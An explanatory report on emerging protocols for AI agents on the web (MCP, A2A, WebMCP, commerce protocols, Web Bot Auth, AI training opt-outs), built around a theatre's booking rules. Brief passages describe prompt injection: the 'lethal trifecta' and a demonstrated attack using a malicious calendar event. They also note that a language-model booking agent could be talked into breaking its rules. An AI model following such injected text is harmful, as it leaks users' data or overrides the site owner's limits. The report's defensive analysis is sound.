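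The theatre may never have heard of the agent's developer. Developers traditionally registered their programs with each service in advance, so the service could check them. MCP has to connect clients and servers with no prior relationship, and *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) notes that attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access. The current version of MCP therefore recommends that clients identify themselves with a web address, where the login server can read a description of the program. This shows who controls the address but not whether the developer is trustworthy.

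### What the theatre can enforce

MCP has no standard field for the theatre's rules on search indexing and AI training. It handles the other three rules unevenly.

| The theatre's rule | What MCP provides | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seat look-ups a minute | The server can refuse further calls | The theatre |
| A person confirms payment | The server can send the customer to a payment page | The theatre, with some help from the client |
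| Agents use the ticket interface | An interface, but no duty to use it | Nobody, through MCP alone |

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to check all inputs, control access and limit call rates. The theatre owns the server, so it has good reason to comply. The specification's rules for clients are weaker, saying only that clients "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show her what they are about to send. An earlier version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) stated that the protocol itself cannot enforce such principles.

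The login also helps the theatre tell whose requests count towards the limit. If it requires a token for seat look-ups, it can count them by customer, even when 500 customers use the same company's agent. Without a token, it has to guess who is making each request from network addresses. MCP has no standard field for announcing the limit either, so an agent will discover it only by exceeding it unless the theatre mentions it in the tool's description.

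Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two ways for a server to ask a customer for confirmation. The server can send a short form for the client to display, such as "Buy two seats for £76?" with a button to accept. The theatre then receives the word "accept" but no proof that a person pressed the button. The server can also send the address of a web page. It must use this method for payment details, so the customer's card number never passes through the agent. Here "accept" means only that the customer agreed to open the page, and the server has to check separately that she paid.

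The web page is the better choice for the theatre, because the theatre controls what the page shows. A completed page still does not prove that a human filled it in, since an agent that controls the customer's browser might have done so. Some clients do not support this method, and the server must not send them such a request. The theatre would have to turn away agents that use those clients or accept a weaker form of confirmation.

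Supabase, a database company, plans to use the same feature to have customers confirm the cost of a new project, according to the announcement of the protocol's July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Supabase had put this off because earlier versions required the connection to stay open while the server waited for an answer. In the July version, the client instead repeats its request with the answer attached.

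### Annotations are only hints

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool can carry four annotations about its behaviour: whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If a server omits an annotation, clients should assume the riskier answer. According to a 2026 post by the protocol's maintainers, clients mostly use the annotations to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

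These annotations mainly protect the user from a careless or dishonest server, whereas the theatre's rules protect the theatre from agents. Their value to the user is limited because a server can label a tool as read-only and still delete her files. Clients must therefore distrust annotations unless they have reason to trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

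None of the four hints covers spending money. The maintainers advise servers to mark a tool as non-destructive if it only adds something, and a ticket purchase arguably adds an order and deletes nothing. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive actions might then make the purchase without asking. The theatre should leave `buy_tickets` at the default, which treats it as destructive. It should also avoid marking the tool as safe to repeat, because a client that lost its connection might then buy the seats twice.

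The maintainers suggest testing each new annotation by asking whether it is "a hint or a contract". If its value depends on its being true, they argue, it belongs in the login system or in the software that runs the tools. By that test, the theatre's limit and its confirmation rule both belong on its server.

The server cannot control which other tools the agent is connected to. The maintainers cite Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, encounter text from an attacker, and send information out. Researchers demonstrated a similar attack using a malicious calendar event and a tool that runs code. The theatre's tools could be harmless on their own and still form part of such a combination, because customers connect tools from several companies to one agent.

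### A2A: asking another agent

The theatre could also run its own booking agent and let customers' agents communicate with it. Google published Agent2Agent (A2A) for this purpose in April 2025.

An A2A agent describes itself in an agent card, a JSON file at /.well-known/agent-card.json. The theatre's might contain:

```
{
  "name": "Riverside Theatre bookings",
  "description": "Books seats and answers questions about access.",
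  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://theatre.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": {},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "book-seats", "name": "Book seats",
      "description": "Finds and sells seats.", "tags": ["tickets"] }
  ]
}
```

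specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists these as the only required fields. The optional ones include login methods and digital signatures. None of the fields lists what a visiting agent must not do. A signature can show that the theatre published the card, but it does not identify the visitor.

The theatre would put its rules in its own agent, which could refuse an eleventh look-up or ask whether the customer has seen the price. This is more flexible than a fixed list of tools, because the two agents can discuss an unusual request, such as moving a wheelchair booking to another night. But if the theatre's agent uses a language model to apply the rules, a persistent visitor might persuade it to break them. The look-up limit and the payment check would be safer in ordinary code.

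A2A changed the address of its agent card from agent.json to agent-card.json in July 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A year later, Jernalczyk's AgentManifest draft proposed the old address for a different file, so software written for early versions of A2A could fetch the wrong one.

More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026), but support can mean many things, and the best-documented uses are not on public websites. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes Huawei using A2A to connect Celia, the assistant on its devices, with agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is adopting it so that phone makers' assistants can start messages and calls. Companies like these can agree on terms beforehand, whereas a theatre cannot do so with a stranger's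 agent.

### WebMCP: tools on the page

WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the customer's browser. The theatre would not need a separate server, and the agent would work within the customer's existing login. InfoQ (2026) describes two ways for a site to do this. A script can register a tool with a name, description and schema, much as in MCP, or the site can add attributes to a form it already has:

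```
<form toolname="buy_tickets"
      tooldescription="Buys the seats in the basket">
```

Another attribute, `toolautosubmit`, allows the agent to submit the form. If the theatre leaves it out, the agent fills in the fields and the customer presses the button. This is probably the easiest way yet to state the theatre's confirmation rule, although an agent that can also click on the page could press the button itself. The draft also includes a function that asks the user for input while a tool is running. Consent management between the parties was still under discussion when Chrome for Developers (2026) updated its security guidance for sites in September.

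Google's Chrome for Developers (2026) says WebMCP lets sites "provide rules for interaction between web applications and agents". These are rules only in a loose sense, because a site mostly supplies tools and explanations, and agents may still ignore them and use the page as before. Separate guidance for agent developers (Chrome for Developers, 2026) recommends assuming that a tool changes something unless its description or annotations clearly say otherwise, and marking text from tools as data so that a model is less likely to treat it as an instruction.

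WebMCP is still experimental. Sites can try it in Chrome 149 to 156, and Chrome's notice, *Intent to Experiment*, estimates a full release in version 157. Microsoft ran its own trial in Edge, and Microsoft's *WebMCP* listed the end date as 17 November 2026. The makers of Firefox and Safari had not publicly signalled support by the time of Chrome's notice.

Microsoft and Google employees edit the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, *WebMCP*. *WebMCP* states that it is not a W3C standard or on the way to becoming one, but notes from another W3C Community Group warn that early implementation could make the present design "effectively permanent". Some parts are still changing. Between February and June, the name of the interface that scripts use changed from `navigator.modelContext` to `document.modelContext`. But once Chrome ships a feature and sites depend on it, other browsers will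 find it hard to propose a different one.

### Four protocols for shopping

MCP leaves each shop to design its own tools. A theatre might call its purchase tool `buy_tickets` while a bookshop calls its own `checkout` and uses different fields, so a model has to work out each one. Shopping protocols define the steps of a purchase in advance. They are a good test of whether rival companies will share rules when sales are at stake.

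| Protocol | Who wrote it | What it covers | How it records the customer's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Checkout and the transfer of payment details | A payment token limited to one shop, a maximum amount and a period of time |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google, with Shopify and large retailers | Checkout, linked accounts and orders | Varies with the payment method, and can include an AP2 mandate |
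| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, with payment companies | Authorisation of a payment | A mandate, which is a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy |
| x402 | Coinbase | Payment for a web request | A signed transfer from a digital wallet |

The records differ in what they could prove if a customer disputed a charge. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's token shows that a payment stayed within certain limits, but not what the customer saw on her screen. An AP2 mandate is stronger evidence because her signature can cover the exact basket and price. She can also sign a mandate in advance, for example to allow the purchase of two seats for under £80, and the theatre then has to decide whether that satisfies its confirmation rule. With x402, the server answers a request with a price and the agent sends back a signed payment. The signature proves that the wallet authorised the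 payment, but an agent may control the wallet and make payments without asking anyone each time.

No shop has to support all four, because they do different jobs. AP2 can authorise a payment within UCP, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes AP2 as the payment layer for shops whose agents communicate over A2A. The theatre could ignore x402 unless it wanted to charge small sums for data or pages.

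The protocols overlap mainly at checkout. OpenAI and Stripe released their protocol in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. Google released UCP in January 2026 for purchases in its AI search and the Gemini app. A shop that wants to sell directly through both ChatGPT and Google's assistants may therefore have to support both protocols, or pay a platform such as Shopify to do it.

Rivals have merged some other protocols. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (not the ACP from OpenAI and Stripe) became part of A2A in August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic then combined OpenAI's Apps SDK with a community project to make MCP Apps, which lets tools display forms and charts inside a chat. Nalley reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all support MCP Apps.

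No two of the four shopping protocols appear to have merged. One likely reason is that the design of a checkout affects which company deals with the customer and perhaps takes a fee, whereas a shared way to connect tools makes every assistant more useful. The companies could negotiate in the Agentic AI Foundation's working group on commerce. Google, OpenAI and Shopify sit on the foundation's board, and Stripe became a member in May 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

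### Who votes and who pays

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025. The founding projects were Anthropic's MCP, Block's goose, which is an agent framework, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and it moved to the AAIF on 17 August 2026. The AAIF's description of its projects at that time did not include any of the four shopping protocols.

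The foundation's membership page, Agentic AI Foundation, lists these dues for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Membership | Dues | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One elected seat for the whole group |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None |
| Associate, for approved non-profits, universities and governments | Free | None, and no vote |

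The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) named eight Platinum members: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They fill all the Platinum places. The foundation's *Governing Board* lists people from seven of these companies, with nobody from Block, and a Shopify executive in the Gold seat. AWS's Nalley chairs the board. An earlier version of the foundation's membership page, *Members*, promised Platinum members "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions". Each Platinum member also appoints one person to the technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects.

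The Agentic AI Foundation had 247 members by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Most have little formal power. A theatre with fewer than 100 employees that was new to the Linux Foundation would pay $10,000 to join. It could take part in working groups but not elect a board member. If it were a charity, it might be able to join for free, but without a vote.

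When the AAIF launched, Melvin Carvalho wrote on a W3C mailing list that it looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied with links to the fees of W3C and the Eclipse Foundation, and said such fees mostly pay for staff. Such fees are normal for a body of this kind. The limit of eight Platinum seats is the more serious problem, because another company cannot buy one even if it has the money.

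The board does not write MCP. Under the project's governance rules, maintainers serve as individuals and no company has a reserved place. Core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, and anyone can contribute ideas. But the two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who both work at Anthropic, can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. Delimarsky became a lead in April 2026, when the project also added Clare Liguori of AWS as a core maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

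Only the lead maintainers can propose a change to these rules, and two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's legal entity for projects must then approve it. Anthropic gave MCP away, but two of its employees still have the final say. Soria Parra told an audience that "little has actually changed" in the project's own governance since the move, the Agentic AI Foundation reported. The merger that produced MCP Apps suggests that the two employees work with competitors, and their position does not show that they favour Anthropic. But the foundation describes A2A's new home as free from any single company's product decisions, and a reader who expected the same of MCP would overestimate the foundation's neutrality.

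### What company leadership gains and costs

MCP probably spread mainly because companies wrote software for it alongside the specification. On the day of the July release, developers could download tools for four programming languages that already supported the new version, and several companies had tested it beforehand. The project counts nearly half a billion downloads of its main toolkits a month. Automated systems download such packages repeatedly, so the count overstates the number of users, but there is far less evidence of use for any new file of conduct rules. At Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, agents now make nearly 20% of customers' interactive queries.

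Practical use also exposes faults that a committee might miss. The maintainers removed long-lived sessions because developers found them hard to run on large systems, and they tightened the login procedure after a year of complaints and suggestions. An IETF working group could have made the same improvements, but probably more slowly.

Rapid changes to the protocol make servers harder to maintain. The July version contains changes that break older software, and the project admits that some developers will have extra work. It now promises at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature it has marked as outdated. A software company can plan around that, but a theatre would need a supplier to keep its server up to date, as most already have for their websites.

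Site operators also have little say in what the protocols make easy. Bloomberg and Shopify are the board members closest to publishers and shops, but neither is much like a local newspaper or a theatre. The group considering new MCP annotations includes Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic. The maintainers point out that these companies build both clients and servers, which gives them a balanced view of the technical problem. But a company that sells an assistant will tend to care more about warnings for its own users than about a standard way for a site to forbid resale or announce a limit. Anyone can copy and change the MCP specification, but a modified version is little help to a site unless the popular agents adopt it.

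The protocols suit a theatre that wants to sell tickets to agents, because it can put its rules in the software that makes the sale. They are much less useful to a newspaper that wants agents to leave its articles alone. If the newspaper runs no MCP server, publishes no agent card and adds no tools to its pages, an agent finds no interface and opens the articles in a browser.

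## Web Bot Auth: how a site can tell which agent is visiting

A newspaper with no interface for agents may still want different rules for different visitors. It might admit an assistant whose developer pays for access and refuse one that copies whole articles. The theatre might let a booking agent it knows look up more seats than one it doesn't know. These rules only work if the site can tell its visitors apart. Web Bot Auth is a proposed way to do that. The agent attaches a digital signature to each request, and the site checks it against a key published online.

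### Why names and network addresses are weak proof

A request normally includes a User-Agent line that names the program, but an agent that a site has refused can change its name, and an impostor can use a name that the site's robots.txt allows. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an honest agent running on Chrome's software may need to present itself as Chrome so that pages display properly, even if its operator wants sites to recognise it.

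Network addresses are harder to fake, and some developers publish lists of the ones they use. But many agents run on rented cloud machines whose addresses belong to the cloud company, so an address reveals little about which business is renting it. A developer could buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. Sites can also look up the name registered for an address, but Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare told a July 2025 meeting that this causes operational problems, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. An agent could also agree on a password with every site, but this is impractical if its users may send it to any site.

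### Signing and checking a request

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. It uses a pair of linked keys. The private key, which the developer keeps secret, makes signatures, and the public key can only check them.

Suppose a customer asks an assistant from an imaginary company, agent.example, to find seats at the theatre. Its request might look like this, with the longest values shortened:

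```
GET /book/seats HTTP/1.1
Host: theatre.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796466600; expires=1796466900;
                 keyid="NFcWBst6..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

1. Before any visit, the company publishes its public keys on its own site, at /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory.
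2. The agent's software lists the parts of the request it will sign. Here they are the theatre's domain ("@authority"), the method (GET), the path and the Signature-Agent line. It adds the time of signing and an expiry time five minutes later.
3. The software signs all of this with the private key and puts the result in the last line.
4. The theatre's server reads the Signature-Agent line and fetches the keys from that site, unless it already has a recent copy.
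5. The server picks the key whose fingerprint matches `keyid` and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed part or if the signature has expired.
6. If the check succeeds, the server applies the theatre's rule for agent.example, such as a higher limit on seat look-ups.

The theatre doesn't have to publish any keys. Jesus and Morrison note that a site needs them only if it sends out its own agents.

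The agent in this example signs more than it has to. Meunier and Major require the signature to cover only the site's domain or the full address, the Signature-Agent line and a few details such as the expiry time. If the agent signs nothing about the destination except the domain, anyone who obtains the request can reuse the signature on a different request to the same site until it expires. A signature from a seat look-up would then also work on a payment request. Signing the method and path prevents this, but someone could still change the contents of a form, such as the number of seats, unless the agent also signs a digest of them. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. They recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which seems far too long for a purchase.

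A server could also accept an impostor if it searches its stored keys by fingerprint alone. A fraudster could publish a key at fraud.example and visit the theatre's site once so that the server stores the key. The fraudster could then send a request that names agent.example but is signed with the fraud.example key. The server would find a match and attribute the request to agent.example, which would have no way of noticing. The draft therefore requires servers to look up each key by both its fingerprint and the address where it was published.

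If someone steals a private key, the developer can only remove the matching public key from its own site. The stolen key keeps working at every other site until that site refreshes its copy of the public key.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the signer holds a key published at the address in the request, but Meunier and Major write that it shows "nothing about who operates the Agent". A fraudster could register a domain that resembles a well-known company's and send valid signatures from it. To connect an address with a company, the theatre needs another source, such as the company's documentation or a list it trusts. After that, the signature is strong evidence that each new request comes from the same source as the earlier ones.

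The signature doesn't identify the customer or show whether she approved a payment, so the theatre cannot use it to limit each customer's look-ups or enforce the confirmation rule.

A site also can't use Web Bot Auth to learn an agent's purpose or whether it will behave. The working group's charter, on IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, excludes defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions and tracking their reputations. A separate draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let a developer publish an agent's purpose and expected request rate, but the site would have to trust the developer to report them accurately.

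The theatre cannot tell from an unsigned request whether the sender is a person, a disguised crawler or an agent working in the customer's own browser, such as Perplexity's Comet. Web Bot Auth helps sites recognise agents that choose to identify themselves. Detecting all other agents is outside the scope of the charter.

### Progress at the IETF

The IETF discussed the idea in Madrid in July 2025, with use cases from Google, OpenAI, the BBC and others, according to the meeting summary *webbotauth* (2025). It approved a working group on 23 October. At the group's first meeting, twelve days later in Montréal, several participants asked what problem it was trying to solve, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations to return to that question. The IETF (2025) minutes record David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledging that many people in the room disagreed with the group's new charter.

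The group was supposed to send a finished specification to the IETF's steering group by April 2026. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft as a working document only on 1 September. The draft is further along than any of the individual submissions for agents.txt, but the group can still change it.

Companies started using signatures without waiting for a standard. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* named ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first members of a "signed agent" category. Amazon worked with Cloudflare so that each business on Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, could sign with its own keys. Sites can then tell those businesses' agents apart instead of treating them all as Amazon's. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on the protocol, reports that Google is experimenting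 with it and that Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel check signatures.

PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* also lists Shopify and the card network Visa among the companies that have implemented the protocol. Payment firms have a reason to want it, since a shop that blocks unfamiliar bots at checkout may turn away agents that are trying to buy something.

### The dispute over gatekeepers

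A developer can sign requests without permission, but a site still has to decide which signatures to trust. The theatre has no staff to research unfamiliar addresses. It could check signatures on its own server with free software that Meunier and Major list, but it would probably prefer to leave the whole job to a company like Cloudflare, which can verify a signature and refuse an unwanted agent before the request reaches the theatre. For a small site, this may be the only realistic way to enforce a rule about particular agents.

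Critics object to the power this gives Cloudflare. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, calls signatures "the right long-term primitive" but argues that the design benefits Cloudflare's business by making it both the arbiter and the on-ramp. Nemethi has since proposed his own draft on agent identity, which makes him a competitor. A panel on the podcast network TWiT, whose guests included Lou Maresca and Shoshana Weissman, raised similar concerns about Cloudflare becoming a universal certificate authority for agents. That comparison overstates Cloudflare's role in the protocol itself, because developers publish their own keys and need no certificate from Cloudflare. It better describes Cloudflare's list of approved agents.

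Cloudflare's proposed answer is a simple registry format for listing the addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone could write such a list, and any site could import it. Cloudflare hopes for an "open ecosystem of curators", in which a theatres' association, for example, could maintain a list of reputable booking agents for its members. This would help operators who look for an alternative, but most would probably keep the list their provider supplies, much as most owners of llms.txt files accepted what their software generated.

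Large developers would also have an advantage under any list based on reputation. At the Montréal meeting, Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare said the proposal was also meant to give bots fair access to the internet. His colleague Nottingham acknowledged a risk of centralisation, because bots build up reputations over time. Alissa Cooper expected commercial companies to be fine and wanted the group to focus on well-meaning independents with few resources. Daniel Gillmor argued that if bots keep disguising themselves and sites keep trying to catch them anyway, the overall effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers".

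Gillmor's argument is hard to dismiss. A student who builds an agent can sign its requests from the first day, but the signature gives the theatre no reason to trust the agent. Default blocking, like Cloudflare's on pages with adverts, makes this worse, because a large developer might negotiate an exception with Cloudflare while the student would have to persuade sites one at a time.

The working group's founders anticipated the problem in an early *DRAFT Charter*, which said that the design should not introduce new "choke points" around the identity of programs other than browsers. The approved charter is softer. It says the group will take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks", though it also requires the group to address the effects on the openness of the web.

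### What signatures could reveal about users

Cloudflare emphasises that signatures for AgentCore's customers do not identify individual users, which is true when thousands of people share one company's agent. But somebody who runs her own agent under her own domain would sign every request with a key linked to her, and sites could use it to connect her visits. Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to particular people for this reason. A key that represents a role would not help much if only one person used it, so people who avoid the large companies' agents could have less privacy than people who use them.

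Gillmor gave another example in Montréal. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, might send a bot to check what prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices. Samuel Schlesinger found this "very compelling". Eric Rescorla wanted to protect anonymous browsing and suggested that the group help sites cope with heavy traffic instead of helping them discriminate between bots.

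Rescorla later developed this into a rival proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026). An agent registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the developer is a registered company or has paid $100, and then issues an endorsement. When the agent visits the theatre, it shows that it holds a valid endorsement by using a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The theatre learns which anchor vouched for the agent but not which agent it is. The theatre then issues the agent a credential that allows a fixed number of requests.

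| What a site might want to do | Web Bot Auth | Anonymous credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Limit requests | Yes, for each address that publishes keys | Yes, for each credential |
| Block one agent | Yes, until it moves to a new address | No, only everyone from the same anchor |
| Review what one agent did | Yes | No |
| Match an agent to a name in robots.txt | Yes | No |
| Admit an agent without recognising it | No | Yes, unless something else reveals it, such as its network address |

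Anonymous credentials would be enough to enforce the theatre's limit of ten look-ups a minute, provided agents could not easily collect extra credentials. They would be of little use against an agent that repeatedly held seats and never paid, because the theatre could not tell it apart from other agents. The two systems therefore suit different rules, and a site might reasonably accept both. The IETF (2026) agenda for July allotted 40 minutes to each.

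Anonymity would still leave gatekeepers in place. Agents would need anchors that most sites accept, and Rescorla and Barnes write that the simplest way to ensure this is to have only a few. They also suggest that a large network hosting many sites could act as its own anchor. Cloudflare could then refuse to endorse a developer, although it could no longer see which endorsed agent was visiting which site. The proposal is at an early stage and has had little security analysis.

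### NIST's work on agent standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in early 2026. The initiative aims to help agents act securely for their users and work across different services, while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the initiative, which supports standards written by industry, partly by holding technical meetings and looking for gaps in existing standards.

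NIST started by asking for advice. CAISI requested information on the security of AI agents, with responses due by 9 March, and another part of NIST published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, with responses due by 2 April. Captain Compliance's *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that CAISI also planned to hold listening sessions, starting in April, on what prevents particular industries from adopting agents, and that NIST intended to follow up with technical guidelines and reference designs.

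The concept paper is broader in scope than Web Bot Auth because it covers authorisation, meaning what an agent may do and on whose behalf. Meunier and Major leave this out. Guidance on authorisation could help the theatre decide what evidence of a customer's approval to accept. But NIST does not regulate companies, so its guidance is voluntary. The initiative is also unlikely to settle the dispute over gatekeepers against the wishes of the largest companies, because it relies on industry to write the standards.

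## The shared AI training opt-out: four companies and an IETF working group

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single robots.txt instruction that lets a website refuse AI training at all four companies. The instruction is a usage preference, meaning that it covers what a company does with a page after fetching it. It does not limit what an agent does on a site, so it helps with only one of the theatre's five rules, the ban on training. But it is the best example so far of a standards body and large companies working on the same signal at the same time, and conduct rules for agents would probably need a similar effort.

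### AIPREF's vocabulary

The IETF's AIPREF working group has spent nearly two years on usage preferences. It has adopted two drafts, one that defines the preferences and one that specifies how to attach them to web pages. The first, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), divides the uses of content into three categories.

| Label | What it covers | What it leaves out |
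|---|---|---|
| `train-ai` | Using content to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model | Training models that only do other tasks, such as ranking |
| `ai-use` | Giving content to a generative AI model as input | Content that the user provided directly |
| `search` | Selecting content and directing users to its original location | Summaries |

A site can allow or refuse each use. If it does neither, its preference is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on whether a company should treat that as permission.

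The theatre's rule forbids training any model on its pages, but `train-ai` is narrower, so a company could still train a model that only ranks or classifies pages. The search category also overrides the other two. If the theatre allows search and refuses training, a search engine may train even a generative model on the listings, as long as it uses the model only for search results that meet the draft's conditions on links and excerpts.

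The group found search harder to define than training. Keller and Thomson's December 2025 draft allowed search results to represent a page only with verbatim excerpts. The September 2026 version also permits translation, transcription and text-to-speech, but it rules out summaries. Excerpts must also help users judge whether a result is relevant. Publishers care whether summaries count as search because someone who has read a summary may not visit the page.

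According to Alissa Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), the IETF working group has made progress on a definition of training and, after a more heated debate, has provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. Members still disagree about what happens when an AI system answers a question. They have variously called this "AI use", "inference" and "grounding" (giving a model web pages to base its answer on).

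This disputed category is the most important one for agents. An agent built on a language model has to read the theatre's listings to choose a performance, which makes the listings input to a generative model. The draft exempts content that the user provided directly, but the group hasn't decided whether that covers a page the user only links to. If it doesn't, a site that set `ai-use=n` would be asking assistants not to read its pages even when users had pasted in the address. A theatre that only wanted to stay out of AI-written answers could unintentionally turn away agents trying to buy tickets.

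The vocabulary draft does address one of the theatre's earlier problems, which was that its manager forbade training in one place while a former web designer had allowed it in another. Under the draft, the more restrictive preference applies, although a contract that permits the use would probably override it. But a company can apply this rule only to the preferences it reads, so it will miss the manager's refusal if it does not support the format the manager used.

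Companies also remain free to ignore a preference. The December version listed some possible reasons, including accessibility, preservation and research. The September version drops the list and takes no position on what would justify ignoring a preference.

### Attaching a preference to a page

AIPREF's second draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), gives sites two ways to express a preference. A server can send a `Content-Usage` line with each page, or the site can add the same kind of line to robots.txt, where it can apply to the whole site or to one path. The Allow and Disallow rules still determine what a crawler may fetch, and `Content-Usage` covers what the crawler's owner may do with the fetched content.

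A change applies only to pages a crawler fetches after it reads the new file. If the theatre refuses training today, companies that collected its listings last month can still train on those copies without violating the preference.

The robots.txt version has two practical weaknesses. A `Content-Usage` line applies only to its own group, so the theatre would have to repeat it in every group that names a crawler. Existing software must also be updated to recognise the new line. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's robots.txt parser, the program that interprets the file, discards lines it does not recognise.

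Neither draft is close to becoming a standard. The IETF document list gave August 2026 as the target for both to reach the next stage. The attachment draft had expired in May, and a note in September's vocabulary draft said that the draft's contents did not reflect the group's consensus "either in whole or part".

### Cloudflare's parallel vocabulary

Cloudflare introduced its own Content Signals without waiting for the working group. They also go in robots.txt, and their three categories, `ai-train`, `ai-input` and `search`, closely resemble AIPREF's. As in AIPREF, `search` excludes AI summaries. IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) proposed the signals as an Internet-Draft, with an expiry date of 4 April 2026.

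The two vocabularies differ most visibly in spelling. A site refuses training with `train-ai=n` in AIPREF's format and with `ai-train=no` in Cloudflare's, and a program written for one would not work with the other.

Cloudflare adds Content Signals to some customers' robots.txt files, so it is also unclear whose preference the line reflects. Keller and Thomson note that a line in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server, and that a company should not assume anything more about who chose it. An AI company could then argue that a default setting is weak evidence of what the site's owner wants.

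### A crawler name that no crawler uses

Kevin Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, avoids the need for a new kind of line. Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted his draft to the IETF on the day of the companies' announcements. He uses an ordinary robots.txt group, but in place of a crawler's name he puts a "policy token", which stands for a purpose. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

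```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This group allows training on the press kit and disallows it on the rest of the site. Google-Extended already works similarly for a single company.

Suppose an AI company has fetched the theatre's Saturday listings and is deciding whether to train on them. Its software uses the robots.txt parser to check whether a crawler called `__usage_ai-training` may fetch that address. The parser finds the group for that name, applies the rule with the longest matching path as usual and returns "disallowed", so the company leaves the page out of its training set.

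Existing parsers can do this because the syntax is unchanged. The token contains only letters, hyphens and underscores, all of which the robots.txt standard permits in a crawler's name. Software that doesn't implement the proposal will treat the group as rules for some other crawler and skip it. A company still has to add the extra look-up and act on the result, but it does not have to replace its parser.

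The wildcard (asterisk) group applies to any ordinary crawler the file doesn't name, but never to the policy token. Otherwise, a site that wrote "Allow: /" for crawlers years ago would appear to allow AI training. A company that reuses its old parser therefore has to check that the file names the token before it relies on the parser's result.

If the file does not name the token, the site has expressed no preference. According to Sasson, Kelley observed that this was true of every robots.txt file when he submitted the draft. Millions of sites that block GPTBot or ClaudeBot have not used the shared signal, although their blocks still apply to those crawlers.

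The signal governs how companies use content and does not stop anyone from fetching a page. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* carried the line "One robots.txt line could soon stop scraping", but later explained this distinction. A site that wants to save server capacity or keep its pages private still needs crawler rules or a firewall.

### The theatre's rule in three syntaxes

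The theatre can put all three formats in one robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Disallow: /book/
Allow: /book/seats

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

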